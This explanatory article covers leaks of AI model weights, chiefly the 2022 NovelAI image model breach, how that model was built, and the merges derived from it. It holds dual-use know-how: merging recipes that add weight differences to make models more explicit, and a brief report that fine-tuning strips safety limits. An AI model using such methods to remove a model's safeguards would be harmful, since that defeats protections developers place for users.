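# Leaks of Mid-Tier AI Model Weights: NovelAI, miqu and Similar Cases

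## What model weights are and what a leak makes possible

An AI model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and a leak happens when people get them without its maker's permission. The weights are nearly all that anyone needs to run the model, so people with a leaked copy can keep using it whatever its maker does. The two best-known leaks of mid-tier models are those of NovelAI's generator of anime-style images, in October 2022, and miqu, a compressed language model from the French company Mistral that appeared online in January 2024. Four other cases resemble them. Stability AI's image model SDXL 0.9 and Meta's language model Llama 3.1 405B both leaked shortly before a planned release. Users shared early-access versions of the image model Illustrious XL in 2024 and 2025, and people copied Gemini Nano, a small Google language model, out of the Chrome browser. One question in each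 case is whether the leak let anyone do something that openly published models did not already allow.

### The file and the service

An AI model of this kind is a very long calculation. A question or a description of a picture goes in as numbers, the computer combines them with other numbers, called weights, layer after layer, and an answer or a picture comes out. Software sets the weights during training. It runs the model on examples, measures how wrong the output is, adjusts each weight to reduce the error, and repeats. The plan of the layers, called the architecture, is short enough for one person to remember, but the weights are billions of numbers that fill many gigabytes.

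Almost all the expense of model weights comes from producing them. RAND (2024), an American research organization, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It put the computing cost of using finished weights at under half a cent for about 750 words of text. Besides computing power, a person who has the weights needs only the model's architecture, which they may be able to work out from the structure of the weights.

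Most paying users never touch this file. They send requests to the developer's computers through a website or an API (a way for one program to send requests to another) and get answers back. In an October 2023 statement quoted by VentureBeat, OpenAI said that outsiders reached its most capable models by API, while the weights stayed with OpenAI and its partner Microsoft. A developer that controls access this way can check who its customers are, watch for misuse, put filters around the model, and change or withdraw it. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) contrast two OpenAI models in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and the company restored the old one. OpenAI can't do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, meaning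 one whose developer has deliberately published the weights for download. That model was being downloaded more than three million times a month.

A leak puts a closed model in the same position as an open-weight model such as gpt-oss-120b, but without its developer's consent. Anyone who has the weights can run the model offline, where no company sees the requests, and leave out any filter the developer had placed around it. They can also alter the model and publish the result. Users of hosted services have some of the same freedom, since some services sell a form of further training and clever prompts can push a hosted model past its limits, but the developer sets the terms of that access and can end it. People who use a leaked copy get no updates or training data and must pay for hardware. They also have no licence, which will deter businesses that take legal advice.

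### Changing a model once you have it

**Fine-tuning** means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of data. The model keeps most of its abilities but shifts towards the new material, such as a drawing style or a manner of conversation, for a tiny fraction of the original training cost. It can also shift away from its maker's rules. Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, Stokel-Walker (2026) reported that in July 2026 the main website for sharing models carried more than 6,500 with tags indicating that their safety limits had been removed.

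Ordinary fine-tuning can change every weight, which leaves a second file as big as the first. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, avoids this. It freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. Take one layer whose weights form a square table *W* of 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, nearly 16.8 million numbers. LoRA trains two thin tables, *U* with 4,096 rows and 8 columns and *V* with 8 rows and 4,096 columns, and the altered layer uses

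*W*′ = *W* + *UV*.

The thin tables together hold 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% of the original. People can post a LoRA file anywhere and swap it in and out, but it works only with a model it fits. A LoRA for a leaked model contains none of the leaked weights but still depends on them.

**Merging** needs no training at all. It makes a new model by combining the weights of two or more existing ones, in the simplest case as a weighted average:

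*W* = *aA* + (1 − *a*)*B*,

where *A* and *B* are the weights at the same position in the two parents and *a* is a share between 0 and 1. Suppose three weights in the first parent are 0.8, −0.4 and 0.1, and the matching three in the second are 0.2, 0.0 and 0.5. With *a* = 0.25 the first becomes 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.35, and the other two come out at −0.10 and 0.40. A merging program repeats this for every position in the file.

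Averaging two models' weights can, a little surprisingly, produce a working model, but it usually fails if the models are unrelated. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) explains why. The units in a layer of a network can be in any order without changing what the network computes, so two networks trained separately will have similar features in different places. Averaging them position by position mixes unrelated features. Two models fine-tuned from the same base model keep its ordering and stay close to it, and this closeness is what makes merging work. According to Song and Zheng, the error of a half-and-half merge exceeds the parents' average error by at most (*L*/8)‖*A* − *B*‖², where ‖*A* − *B*‖ is the distance between the two sets of weights and *L* measures how sharply the error can curve as the weights change.

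*Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026) describes "task vectors", which Ilharco and colleagues introduced in a 2023 paper. A task vector is calculated by subtracting a base model's weights from those of a fine-tuned version, and it captures what the fine-tuning added. Anyone can then add it to another model from the same base. So if a company secretly fine-tunes a public model and the result leaks, outsiders can isolate the company's contribution and add it to their own models built on that base. The resulting models may perform poorly, however. The 2026 paper finds that which merging method works depends strongly on how long each of the models being merged was trained, and it cites earlier evidence that overtrained models merge badly.

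Merging also obscures a model's ancestry. If a leaked model supplies a quarter of one merge, and that merge supplies half of the next, the leaked model contributes an eighth of the second merge, whose file may have a new name and no mention of the leak. This makes it difficult to trace the descendants of NovelAI's image model.

**Quantization** shrinks a model by storing each weight with fewer bits, and is meant to leave its behaviour unchanged. At 16 bits each, 70 billion weights take up 140 gigabytes (70 × 16 ÷ 8), which requires at least two 80-gigabyte data-centre cards. At 5 bits each, they take up about 44 gigabytes, which just fits on two 24-gigabyte gaming cards that a determined hobbyist can own.

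A program can make the file smaller by rounding the weights. Kurt (2026), in *Which Quantization Should I Use?*, studied the formats used by llama.cpp, a free program for running language models on ordinary machines. The standard formats divide the weights into blocks of 32 and store one scale *s* for each block and one small whole number *q* for each weight. In the simplest formats, the program recovers each weight as *s* × *q*. If the scale is 0.1, a weight of 0.37 is stored as 4 and recovered as 0.40. Storing the scales also takes space, so the newer "5-bit" formats use about 5.2 to 5.5 bits per weight, and a file of 70 billion weights takes up about 46 to 48 gigabytes.

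The model loses more quality as more bits are removed. As a rule of thumb, each bit removed doubles the typical rounding error. Kurt tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model, and found that the most aggressive 3-bit format shrank the file by 77% and lowered the average score on five tests from 69.5 to 65.5. The score for grade-school mathematics fell from 77.6 to 68.3, while the score on a common-sense test hardly changed. Nobody can reverse the rounding, because the discarded digits are gone. Converting the file back to 16 bits restores only its size. This limits miqu, which reached the public only in quantized form.

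### What counts as a weight leak

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts weights, a discrete digital object that a company can isolate on guarded servers, with the know-how of AI research, which sits in code, documents and people's heads and can escape in a conversation. Because weights are a discrete object, a leak can usually be defined simply as someone having a working copy without the maker's permission. This applies whether a burglar, an employee or a paying customer let the copy out, so a customer who is allowed to keep a copy but passes it to the public has caused a leak, even though nobody broke in.

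Deliberate open-weight releases fall outside the definition. So does training a new model to imitate an old one's answers, since that produces different weights. Two 2026 incidents involving the American company Anthropic also fall outside it, though both were called leaks. In March, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code* that the company had accidentally published around 500,000 lines of code for Claude Code, the software that surrounds its model and connects it to other tools, but not the model's weights. In April, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* that a handful of people in a private chat group had used the restricted model Claude Mythos, partly through a contractor's access. They gained entry to a service, with no reported copying of weights.

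### Mid-tier, as of when?

A mid-tier model is useful enough to sell or restrict, but clearly weaker than the frontier models of its time or good only in a niche. The classification depends largely on the date. RAND defines frontier models as those that match or exceed the most advanced ones at the time of their development, so a model can lose that standing even if its weights don't change.

The progress of open-weight models shows how quickly a closed model can lose its advantage. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, scored models against the best results of their period, set at 100. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7 and Meta's open-weight Llama 2 scored 39.9. Open models did not close that gap until July 2024, with Llama 3.1 405B. GPT-4o lost its advantage faster. DeepSeek V3, a Chinese open-weight model, matched it in December 2024, seven months after GPT-4o's release. Epoch AI, which tracks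 AI progress, estimates that the best open-weight models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026.

When they leaked, NovelAI's model was mid-tier because of its niche, and miqu because of its capability. Miqu's classification is more debatable. RAND wrote in 2024 of one known leak, "and arguably two", of a model among the most capable of its time, and its footnote cites news stories about miqu and Meta's LLaMA. The headline of the miqu story described the model as "nearing" GPT-4's performance. GPT-4 was already ten months old by then, so even by that generous description miqu was below the frontier.

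When people talk about leaked weights, most have LLaMA in mind. Meta announced this family of language models, the largest with 65 billion weights, in February 2023 and gave them to researchers whom it approved case by case, under a licence that barred commercial use. Within a week or two, a user of the message board 4chan had posted a link to a copy. CyberScoop reported that the files spread by torrent, in which downloaders pass pieces to one another, so there is no central server to shut down. Al-Sibai, in *Facebook’s Powerful ChatGPT Competitor Leaks on 4Chan*, thought the most likely source was someone with early access. Meta did not deny the leak, defended its policy of sharing with researchers, and sent takedown requests on copyright grounds. According to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, no major technology firm's proprietary model had leaked to the public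 before, though the model of a much smaller company, NovelAI, had leaked five months earlier. LLaMA dominates the discussion partly for that reason and partly because of what others built around it. The software llama.cpp is named after it, and Stanford researchers quickly fine-tuned it into Alpaca, which follows instructions, but held back Alpaca's weights while they talked to Meta. *Runaway LLaMA*, a commentary from the time, found it ironic that careful researchers would respect Meta's terms while bad actors would not.

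### Four things to ask of each leak

A fair assessment of a leak starts with **how much better the leaked model was than the best open-weight model available that day**. Comparing it with no model would credit the leak with abilities that anyone could have downloaded legally. LLaMA's fame is a poor guide to the effect of other leaks, because a leak can attract many users and still add little to what they could already do.

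The next factor is **how long that advantage lasted**. The lead time runs from the leak to the first openly released model that is as good for the same use. Even an excellent model has a lead time of only one day if it leaks the day before its scheduled publication. LLaMA's lead time was at most four and a half months, since Meta published the stronger Llama 2 in July 2023. A lead time is often a range, because it is hard to judge when another model is as good. *How far behind are open models?* compared open and closed models on 17 benchmarks and found open ones 8 to 10 months behind on tests with private questions but only 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. For image models, where quality is a matter of taste, the better evidence may be which model people chose to build on.

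**What people built** shows whether anyone used the advantage. This includes fine-tuned versions, LoRAs, merges and any harmful uses for which there is evidence. A long list of derived models is weaker evidence if their makers could have got much the same result from an open-weight model.

The last question is **what the developer did next**: whether it demanded takedowns, kept quiet, brought forward a release or changed how it distributed later models. None of these can recall the copies already made, but the developer can shorten the lead time, most directly by publishing the model itself.

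## The NovelAI breach of October 2022 and how the leaked model worked

Anlatan, a company based in Delaware, opened NovelAI in 2021 as a subscription website for writing stories with a language model. On 3 October 2022 the site added an image generator that specialised in anime. Three days later the company announced a breach of its code repositories, and soon anyone with a decent graphics card could run the generator at home for free.

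### The breach

The generator drew immediate attention in Japan. By 13 October, users of Pixiv, a Japanese site for illustrators, had posted 2,111 works under the tag #NovelAI, according to iiab.live's *NovelAI*, an encyclopedia article that quotes press reports from the time. One of those reports, from the Japanese site Gigazine, says NovelAI announced on Twitter on 6 October that intruders had got into Anlatan's repository on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and that its source code had leaked. Another Japanese outlet, ASCII.jp, dated the leak to 8 October. The company's announcement is better evidence of when the breach happened, and the later date may reflect when most people first saw the files.

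How the intruders got in remains unclear. Analytics India Magazine reported that a 4chan user had extracted the model with "an exploit on GitHub", which could mean a flaw in GitHub itself or something simpler, such as a stolen password. ASCII.jp wrote in December that nobody had disclosed the method. The files then spread by torrent, as LLaMA's later did. Torrents work only while people keep sharing them, and the ordinary download links were less durable. On 19 October novelai.dev's *新闻* ("News"), a Chinese community guide, warned that links to the models were going dead and asked readers with spare capacity to help host copies.

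The leak contained the image checkpoints that ran the live service, the code NovelAI had used to train them, and other private repositories. According to Gigazine, the announcement of 6 October mentioned only source code. ASCII.jp said only that the code was probably genuine. Firmer evidence came in late November, when GitHub (2022) published a copyright complaint from Anlatan. The company wrote that it had caught the same user for a second time distributing "our model and development code", and that the user had also pasted in part of its backend, the software that runs the service behind the website. The complaint listed 23 copies that other users had made of the repository. Anlatan swore to the complaint's accuracy under penalty of perjury, so there is little reason to doubt that the leaked weights were genuine.

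On 11 October, five days after announcing the breach, NovelAI published *NovelAI Improvements on Stable Diffusion*, a post explaining how it had built the model. NovelAI presented it as a technical overview of three months' work and didn't mention the leak. The post is the best source on why the stolen files were valuable, and it also disclosed much of what a competitor might have hoped to learn from them.

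### A public model and a disputed collection of pictures

NovelAI built its image model on Stable Diffusion, which the British company Stability AI had released with open weights in August 2022. NovelAI's researchers had had early access to it. Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, which turns noise into a picture step by step, and it has three main parts. A text encoder turns the prompt into lists of numbers. A network called the U-net takes a noisy picture and those numbers, and estimates which part of the picture is noise. The program subtracts some of that noise and repeats the process, typically a few dozen times. An autoencoder (VAE) converts between full-size pictures and the compressed form in which the U-net works.

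To train the U-net, a program takes a picture with its description, compresses it, adds a random amount of noise and asks the network to guess the noise. The error to reduce is

‖*ε* − *U*(*z*, *t*, *c*)‖²,

where *ε* is the noise that the program added, *z* the noisy picture, *t* the noise level and *c* the encoded description. NovelAI continued this training on its own pictures. When NovelAI officially released the V1 weights in 2024, it published only the U-net and the autoencoder and told users to copy everything else from Stable Diffusion 1.4. The text encoder in the leaked model was therefore the public one, and nearly everything NovelAI had added sat in the U-net.

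The company sold two versions of its image model, "Curated" and "Full". According to NovelAI's *Image Generation Models*, Curated was trained on a smaller, cleaner set of pictures and is recommended for anyone who wants to avoid sensitive images, while Full was trained on a larger set and handles "cruder concepts" better.

Most of the pictures came from Danbooru, a website whose users upload anime art and label each picture with short tags for hair colour, clothing, pose, expression and the name of the character. One of NovelAI's sample prompts shows how much detail such tags can capture. It describes a girl waving at the viewer, with purple eyes, short blonde hair, an open-mouthed smile, a ruffled red blouse, a pleated skirt and a green scarf. Ordinary web captions rarely describe a picture this fully, so years of unpaid tagging by Danbooru's users had produced unusually detailed material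 for training an anime model.

Many of the artists had not agreed to their work being used for training. Much of Danbooru consists of work that other people have copied from Pixiv and Twitter, and when NovelAI's Twitter account confirmed that it had trained on the site, artists in Japan objected, some of them particularly because NovelAI charged money. By 5 October, a day before the breach became public, Danbooru had issued a statement in Japanese saying that it had no connection with NovelAI and that "we do not endorse nor condone what they are doing". It was less clear whether the training was illegal. According to iiab.live's summary of press coverage, the lawyer Kosuke Terauchi pointed out that Japan had changed its law in 2018 to allow the collection of copyrighted works for machine learning, while in the United States, where Anlatan is based, the question depended on the general doctrine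 of fair use. Two months after the artists' protest, Anlatan was relying on copyright to get its leaked model taken down.

### Getting the model to read tags

A model trained on dense tags has to keep the features described by one tag from affecting those described by another. NovelAI's staff tested this with the prompt "Hatsune Miku, Red Dress". Hatsune Miku is a virtual pop singer with long turquoise hair, and until a certain point in training, the model tended to add the red of the dress to her hair and eyes.

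NovelAI put part of the blame on the text encoder. It belongs to CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to judge how well a caption matches a picture. A prompt enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes through twelve layers. After each layer every token has its own list of numbers, known as its hidden state. CLIP's original job required it to squeeze the whole caption into a single list at the end, for comparison with a picture, and in the last layer the hidden states change abruptly in preparation for this. Stable Diffusion used the states that came out of that last layer. NovelAI took them from the layer before:

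*c* = *N*(*h*₁₁) in place of *c* = *N*(*h*₁₂),

where *h*₁₁ and *h*₁₂ are the hidden states after layers 11 and 12 and *N* is the rescaling step with which CLIP normally finishes.

Google had already used the second-to-last layer of a text encoder in its image model Imagen, and people on the chat server of EleutherAI, an open research group, had suggested that it might work better. Stable Diffusion worked with the altered input even before further training, with a slight loss of accuracy. After training on it, NovelAI found that the model learned to separate concepts faster and assigned colours more reliably. The company gave no scores for this comparison, so the evidence is its staff's judgement of test pictures. Anyone who ran the leaked weights had to make the same change, using a setting that image programs call "CLIP skip 2".

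The encoder also limited prompt length. CLIP accepts 75 tokens plus a start and an end marker, and a long list of tags soon exceeds that. NovelAI raised the limit to 225 by dividing the prompt into pieces. For a prompt of 160 tokens, the software adds end markers to reach 225, the next multiple of 75, then cuts the result into three pieces of 75. It runs each piece through CLIP separately and joins the outputs end to end, so the U-net receives all three at once. CLIP therefore encodes each piece without the context of the others, but this matters less for a list of tags than for a sentence.

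The unmodified Stable Diffusion could use some of the extra text without retraining. NovelAI varied the length of prompts during training so that its model would handle short and long ones equally well. The software also had to pad a second input. At each step a diffusion model normally makes two estimates of the noise, one with the prompt (*e*ₚ) and one with an empty or negative prompt (*e*₀), and exaggerates the difference:

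*e* = *e*₀ + *s*(*e*ₚ − *e*₀).

A larger *s* makes the picture follow the prompt more closely. NovelAI padded the two prompts to the same length so the model could process them together.

### Aspect ratio bucketing

The most widely adopted change concerned the shape of the training pictures. Graphics processors work efficiently only when they handle pictures in batches, and all the pictures in a batch must be the same size. Developers commonly cropped each picture to a square around its center, which cuts the head and feet off a drawing of a standing figure. A model trained this way learns to draw people without heads and swords that run out of the frame. It also learns wrong labels, because a picture tagged "crown" may no longer contain a crown after cropping. Cropping at random positions helped only slightly, and padding every picture to a common size would have wasted computation.

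NovelAI sorted its pictures into buckets of similar shape and drew each batch from a single bucket. To list the buckets, a program increases the width from 256 to 1,024 pixels in steps of 64. For each width, it finds the greatest height, up to 1,024 pixels, that keeps the area within 512 × 768 = 393,216 pixels. Every side in the sample output with the company's code is a multiple of 64, so the program rounds the height down.

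| Width | 393,216 ÷ width | Height of the bucket |
|--|--|--|
| 256 | 1,536 | 1,024 |
| 320 | 1,228.8 | 1,024 |
| 384 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| 448 | 877.7 | 832 |
| 512 | 768 | 768 |
| 576 | 682.7 | 640 |
| 640 | 614.4 | 576 |

The program continues until the width reaches 1,024, then repeats the procedure with width and height swapped. Finally, it deletes duplicates and adds a 512 × 512 square, for a total of 19 buckets.

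For example, a picture 800 pixels wide and 1,200 high has an aspect ratio (width divided by height) of 0.667. The program compares this with the ratio of every bucket and picks the closest, here 512 × 768, whose ratio is also 0.667. It then shrinks the picture to 64% of its original width and height without cropping it. A square crop would have removed a third of the picture.

Most pictures don't match a bucket's ratio exactly. A drawing of 900 × 1,200 pixels has a ratio of 0.75, and the nearest bucket is 512 × 704, with a ratio of 0.727. The program scales the drawing to 528 × 704, so that it just covers the bucket, and trims 16 pixels from the width. The error, the gap between the two ratios, is 0.023. Across the collection the mean error was 0.033, and NovelAI wrote that the cropping usually removed less than 32 pixels.

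The sample output also shows that a square crop would have cut off part of most pictures. It covers about 5.31 million pictures and has the same mean error that NovelAI reported for its training data, so it very probably describes that data. Only 8% of the pictures went into the square bucket. More than two thirds were taller than they were wide, and 41% went into the 512 × 704 bucket. The program rejected 344 for being too long and thin.

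NovelAI chose among the buckets at random, giving each a chance proportional to the number of pictures left in it. With 900 pictures left in one bucket and 100 in another, the first would be chosen nine times in ten. If all buckets had equal chances, the small ones would run out early, and the end of training would consist entirely of the most common shapes. Pictures that did not fill a complete batch went into a separate mixed bucket.

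NovelAI published the bucketing code under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and sell it with hardly any conditions, so nobody needed the stolen files to build on it. The developer who wrote it explained the release by saying, "I personally don't want another base model trained with center crops". The release left out the code that loads the images, which the developer thought others could easily write themselves. In September 2023 the programmer jamesWalker55 (2023) reduced the bucketing code to one short function in *A single function for NovelAI aspect ratio bucketing*. The chip maker NVIDIA now includes a similar tool in its training software. NVIDIA's *multi tier bucketing* also sets a maximum number of pixels and, by default, increases the side lengths in steps of 64.

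### Hypernetworks and the quarrel over who copied whom

NovelAI's subscribers could already steer its story generator with "modules", small add-ons for a particular author or theme, and the company wanted the same for pictures. It first tried training a new pseudo-word for each theme, leaving the model alone. This held too little information. It then turned to what it called hypernetworks, which a developer known as Kurumuz had begun working on in 2021 for text. (Researchers had used the word since 2016 for something else, a network that generates or alters another network's weights.)

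A NovelAI hypernetwork acts at the point where the text enters the picture. In the U-net's cross-attention layers, each region of the picture has a list of numbers called a query, *q*, and each token of the prompt has two, a key *k* and a value *v*. The region takes in a weighted average of the values, and the weight for token *i* is proportional to

exp(*q* · *k*ᵢ / √*d*),

where *d* is the length of the lists. So the keys determine which words a region responds to, and the values determine what it gets from them. The hypernetwork passes the keys and values through small extra networks, turning *k* into *f*(*k*) and *v* into *g*(*v*), and leaves the rest of the U-net untouched. Unlike a LoRA, it changes the numbers passing through the model and not the weights.

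According to NovelAI, hypernetworks sometimes matched or outperformed fine-tuning. Their advantage was greatest with few training pictures, since fine-tuning on a small set makes a model forget how to draw other things. The layers nearest the U-net's input and output fitted the examples too closely, so the company penalised changes there. Larger hypernetworks were more accurate but slowed the service down.

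Hypernetworks also caused a bitter dispute. Many hobbyists ran Stable Diffusion through a free program, usually called the web UI, by a developer known as AUTOMATIC1111. After the leak, the developer added support for hypernetworks, which let the program use the leaked add-ons along with the leaked model. Analytics India Magazine reported that NovelAI's team accused the developer of stealing its code, and called the charge unfounded. novelai.dev instead attributes the accusation to Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI. The developer replied that the disputed function came from open research code published in December 2021 and that NovelAI had, if anything, copied from the web UI. Moderators of the Stable Diffusion chat server then asked the developer to remove the feature, and banned AUTOMATIC1111 from the server when the developer refused.

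The timing suggests that the leak prompted the feature, whoever was right about the code. The web UI quickly caught up with the paid service. On 10 October, four days after the announcement, testers reported that it would run on a laptop-class graphics card with 4 gigabytes of memory. A day later it gained a setting that brought its pictures close to those from NovelAI's site. By 9 November users had worked out how two of the site's remaining features operated. "Variation" fed a finished picture back into the model at a fixed strength with a new random seed, and "Enhance" enlarged the picture first.

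### What only the weights gave

Anyone who read NovelAI's post could have adopted its methods without using the leak. Using the second-to-last layer requires a small code change, supporting longer prompts requires little more, and the post explains bucketing in enough detail to implement it. Stable Diffusion was free to download, and Danbooru's pictures and tags were publicly viewable. The post omitted the length of the training, the hardware and settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each example shifts the weights. The leaked training code could have filled some of those gaps.

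A newcomer who knew the method would still have had to collect and clean millions of pictures, rent data-centre hardware and work through training failures that NovelAI had already dealt with. The company hasn't published what V1 cost. The leaked weights contained the result of all this work, including the appearance of individual characters the model had learned by name. Subscribers could already make erotic pictures on the site, so the leak did more to make the model free than to remove a safeguard.

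The weights also reflected choices that NovelAI had made about its data. *NovelAI Diffusion V3*, an anonymous user guide, cites leaked data as evidence that NovelAI had filtered artists' names out of V1's tags, and adds that NovelAI left them in for the third version in November 2023. If the guide is right, people who ran the leaked model could not get a particular artist's style by typing a name, and had to train an add-on for it. They could do that, or merge the weights with another model, on the day they downloaded them.

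## What people built from the NovelAI model

About a month after the breach, an anonymous developer in China released Anything V3, a further-trained version of NovelAI's leaked model. Hobbyists merged Anything V3 with other models and often mixed in more of the leaked files. The merged models were among the most popular anime models of 2023, and some had licences that let anyone republish them or use them commercially.

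### Anything V3 and its relatives

In the autumn of 2022, questianon kept an almost daily log of Stable Diffusion news for hobbyists, called *SD RESOURCE GOLDMINE 2*. The entry for 7 and 8 November lists versions 2.1 and 3 of a model called Anything and describes them as a Chinese continuation of NovelAI's training. Questianon thought the new model drew more detailed characters and backgrounds than NovelAI's, though its pictures sometimes looked overprocessed.

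The files spread between language communities within days. They were on the Chinese company Baidu's storage service, which is awkward to use from abroad, so questianon added instructions for downloading them without a Baidu account. Someone had already put a copy on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Questianon also warned that the files might contain malicious code, because most checkpoints then came in a format that can run code when opened, and nobody knew who had made this one. Two scanning tools found nothing, but questianon did not consider that a guarantee of safety.

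Chinese users also compiled prompts that worked well with NovelAI's model into a shared manual called 元素法典 ("Code of Elements"), which presented them as magic spells. According to *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023), the American website Civitai quietly opened at about the same time, in late 2022, as a place to share versions of Stable Diffusion. Its users found it much easier than Hugging Face for images because they could see at a glance what each model's pictures looked like.

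By the second half of 2023, NovelAI's model had many descendants. In *The Best Stable Diffusion Anime Models (Comparison)*, Kev grouped Anything, the OrangeMix series, Counterfeit, MeinaMix and PastelMix among them, and wrote that most popular anime models could trace their ancestry to it "in some way". This is one enthusiast's judgement, and the guide lists the same creator and description for Counterfeit and MeinaMix, apparently through a copying mistake.

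A model's name is also poor evidence of where it came from. According to Kev, Anything's creator abandoned versions 4 and 4.5, and someone else made the models that circulate under those names, which have a noticeably different style. The original creator later returned with version 5, which follows prompts more closely, but still recommended version 3 to beginners.

### One merge, step by step

The OrangeMix series is the best documented. A user called WarriorMama777 published it on Hugging Face, partly to give easy access to models that were common in the Japanese community, and it has more than 3,800 likes there. WarriorMama777 listed the recipe for nearly every model on the *OrangeMixs* page and credited much of the method to anonymous posters on a message board.

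AbyssOrangeMix2 comes in three versions, ranging from one for general audiences to one for explicit pictures. The recipe uses five models. Two are files from the leak: NovelAI's full model (*F*) and a milder one labelled "sfw", for "safe for work" (*C*), presumably the version NovelAI sold as Curated. The others are Anything V3, a photorealistic merge called BasilMix, and Gape60 (*G*), a version of NovelAI's model fine-tuned on explicit pictures.

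| Version | How WarriorMama777 made it |
|--|--|
| General (*S*) | Anything V3 and BasilMix, averaged in different proportions in each part of the U-net |
| Erotic (*E*) | *E* = *S* + 0.3(*F* − *C*) |
| Explicit (*H*) | *H* = *E* + 0.3(*G* − *F*) |

The general version is a weighted average, but each of the 25 blocks into which merging tools divide the U-net has its own weighting. Seven blocks in the middle of the network come entirely from Anything V3, eight others come entirely from BasilMix, and the remaining ten mix the two in varying shares. Anything V3's average share across the blocks is 48%. The merge was meant to take realistic bodies from BasilMix while keeping the anime faces, and users had found by trial and error which blocks affected bodies and which affected faces. WarriorMama777 admitted that fingers still came out right only 30 to 50% of the time.

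The erotic version works like the task vectors described earlier, because adding 30% of *F* − *C* pushes the merge towards whatever NovelAI's full model does differently from the milder one. Suppose one weight is 0.40 in *S*, 0.50 in *F* and 0.40 in *C*. In the erotic version it becomes 0.40 + 0.3 × (0.50 − 0.40) = 0.43. If the same weight is 0.60 in *G*, it becomes 0.43 + 0.3 × (0.60 − 0.50) = 0.46 in the explicit version.

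Combining the two formulas gives *H* = *S* + 0.3(*G* − *C*), so the full model cancels out of the explicit version. The explicit version still uses leaked material, because *C* is a leaked file and *G* is a fine-tune of one. The general version's recipe includes no leaked file, but the model derives indirectly from leaked weights through Anything V3.

WarriorMama777 listed each model in the merge with its hash, a long number calculated from a file's contents. Files with the same hash are almost certainly identical, so anyone with a copy of the leak could confirm which file went into the merge.

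WarriorMama777 released all of this under CreativeML OpenRAIL-M, the same licence as Stable Diffusion's, which allows redistribution and commercial use subject to a list of banned uses. NovelAI had never granted these permissions for its leaked model. In a disclaimer on the page, WarriorMama777 acknowledges that many of the merges used NovelAI's model, "whose model data itself is also a leak", and adds that people should watch the situation carefully. The only warning against commercial use covers one variant of AbyssOrangeMix3, because it contains ChilloutMix, which inherited a non-commercial licence from another openly published model.

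For AbyssOrangeMix3, WarriorMama777 removed blocks one by one to see what each contributed. Erotic content seemed to depend on a few blocks near the output, while others mainly affected light, shadow or paint texture. The final recipe therefore added half of the NovelAI and Gape60 differences everywhere except in six blocks that had spoiled faces and muscles. WarriorMama777 made one favourite variant, AOM3A1B, by accidentally choosing the wrong option in the merging program.

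Repeated merging diluted these ingredients. AOM3A1B made up 60% of a model that made up 40% of the next, which made up 70% of VividOrangeMix in November 2023. AOM3A1B therefore accounts for about 17% of VividOrangeMix (0.6 × 0.4 × 0.7), ignoring some LoRAs added along the way. WarriorMama777 noticed that the older elements were fading and made an extra version that added another 25% of the difference between NovelAI's two models to most blocks. People were still using the original leaked files as ingredients more than a year after the breach.

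Other people also copied the method. *aichan pick*, a collection of merges from the forum arcalive, includes Treebark, a model by a user with a Korean name. Treebark starts from Anything V3, adds the same two differences in other amounts, and mixes in BasilMix with the same 25 shares as AbyssOrangeMix2.

### How far the ancestry can be established

OrangeMixs has unusually full records. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) mapped family trees among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, using the parents that uploaders had declared. Only 67% of the models had any descriptive page. According to *modelDNA* (2026), the field for naming a parent is optional and Hugging Face does not verify it. The paper cites an earlier finding that more than 60% of the site's models have no documented parent. Uploaders who used a leaked model have another reason to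 leave the field blank.

Laufer and colleagues also found that child models tend to have more permissive licences than their parents, sometimes in conflict with the parent's terms. The treatment of NovelAI's weights in OrangeMixs was an extreme case of this.

When the files are available, researchers can compare weights directly, since a fine-tuned model's weights usually stay close to its parent's. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) tested this on five official versions of Stable Diffusion whose history was known. It reconstructed all but one link, mistakenly placing version 1.4 as a child of version 1.3 rather than its sibling.

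Merges need a further calculation. *modelDNA* takes a sample of weights from the merged model and from its possible parents, then looks for the shares that best reproduce the merge. With two candidates *A* and *B* and a merge *M*, it chooses *a* and *b* to minimise

‖*M* − *aA* − *bB*‖².

This approach recovered the proportions of merges whose recipes were public, and it should also work for a suspected descendant of NovelAI's model. However, block-by-block merges have different proportions in each block, which must be estimated separately. All the candidates also descend from Stable Diffusion, which accounts for much of their similarity, so an investigator would have to compare how each model differs from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Since 2024, the investigator could use NovelAI's official copy of the weights as the reference instead of the leaked files.

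Pictures alone are much weaker evidence of a model's origin. In *Fingerprints Run in the Family*, Chen, Tan and colleagues (2026) averaged technical traces across a set of pictures from one generator and matched the result to the nearest known model. They identified the right base model in 551 of 576 sets from lightly fine-tuned models and merges, but in only 1 of 360 sets from models heavily fine-tuned towards a new style. Replacing only the autoencoder's decoder caused the method to attribute all 24 sets from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to version 2.1. Users of anime merges routinely swapped decoders, and OrangeMixs recommends its own. *CSF* (2026), another study on identifying image models from their output, also lists merging and decoder swaps among the changes that can obscure a model's origin.

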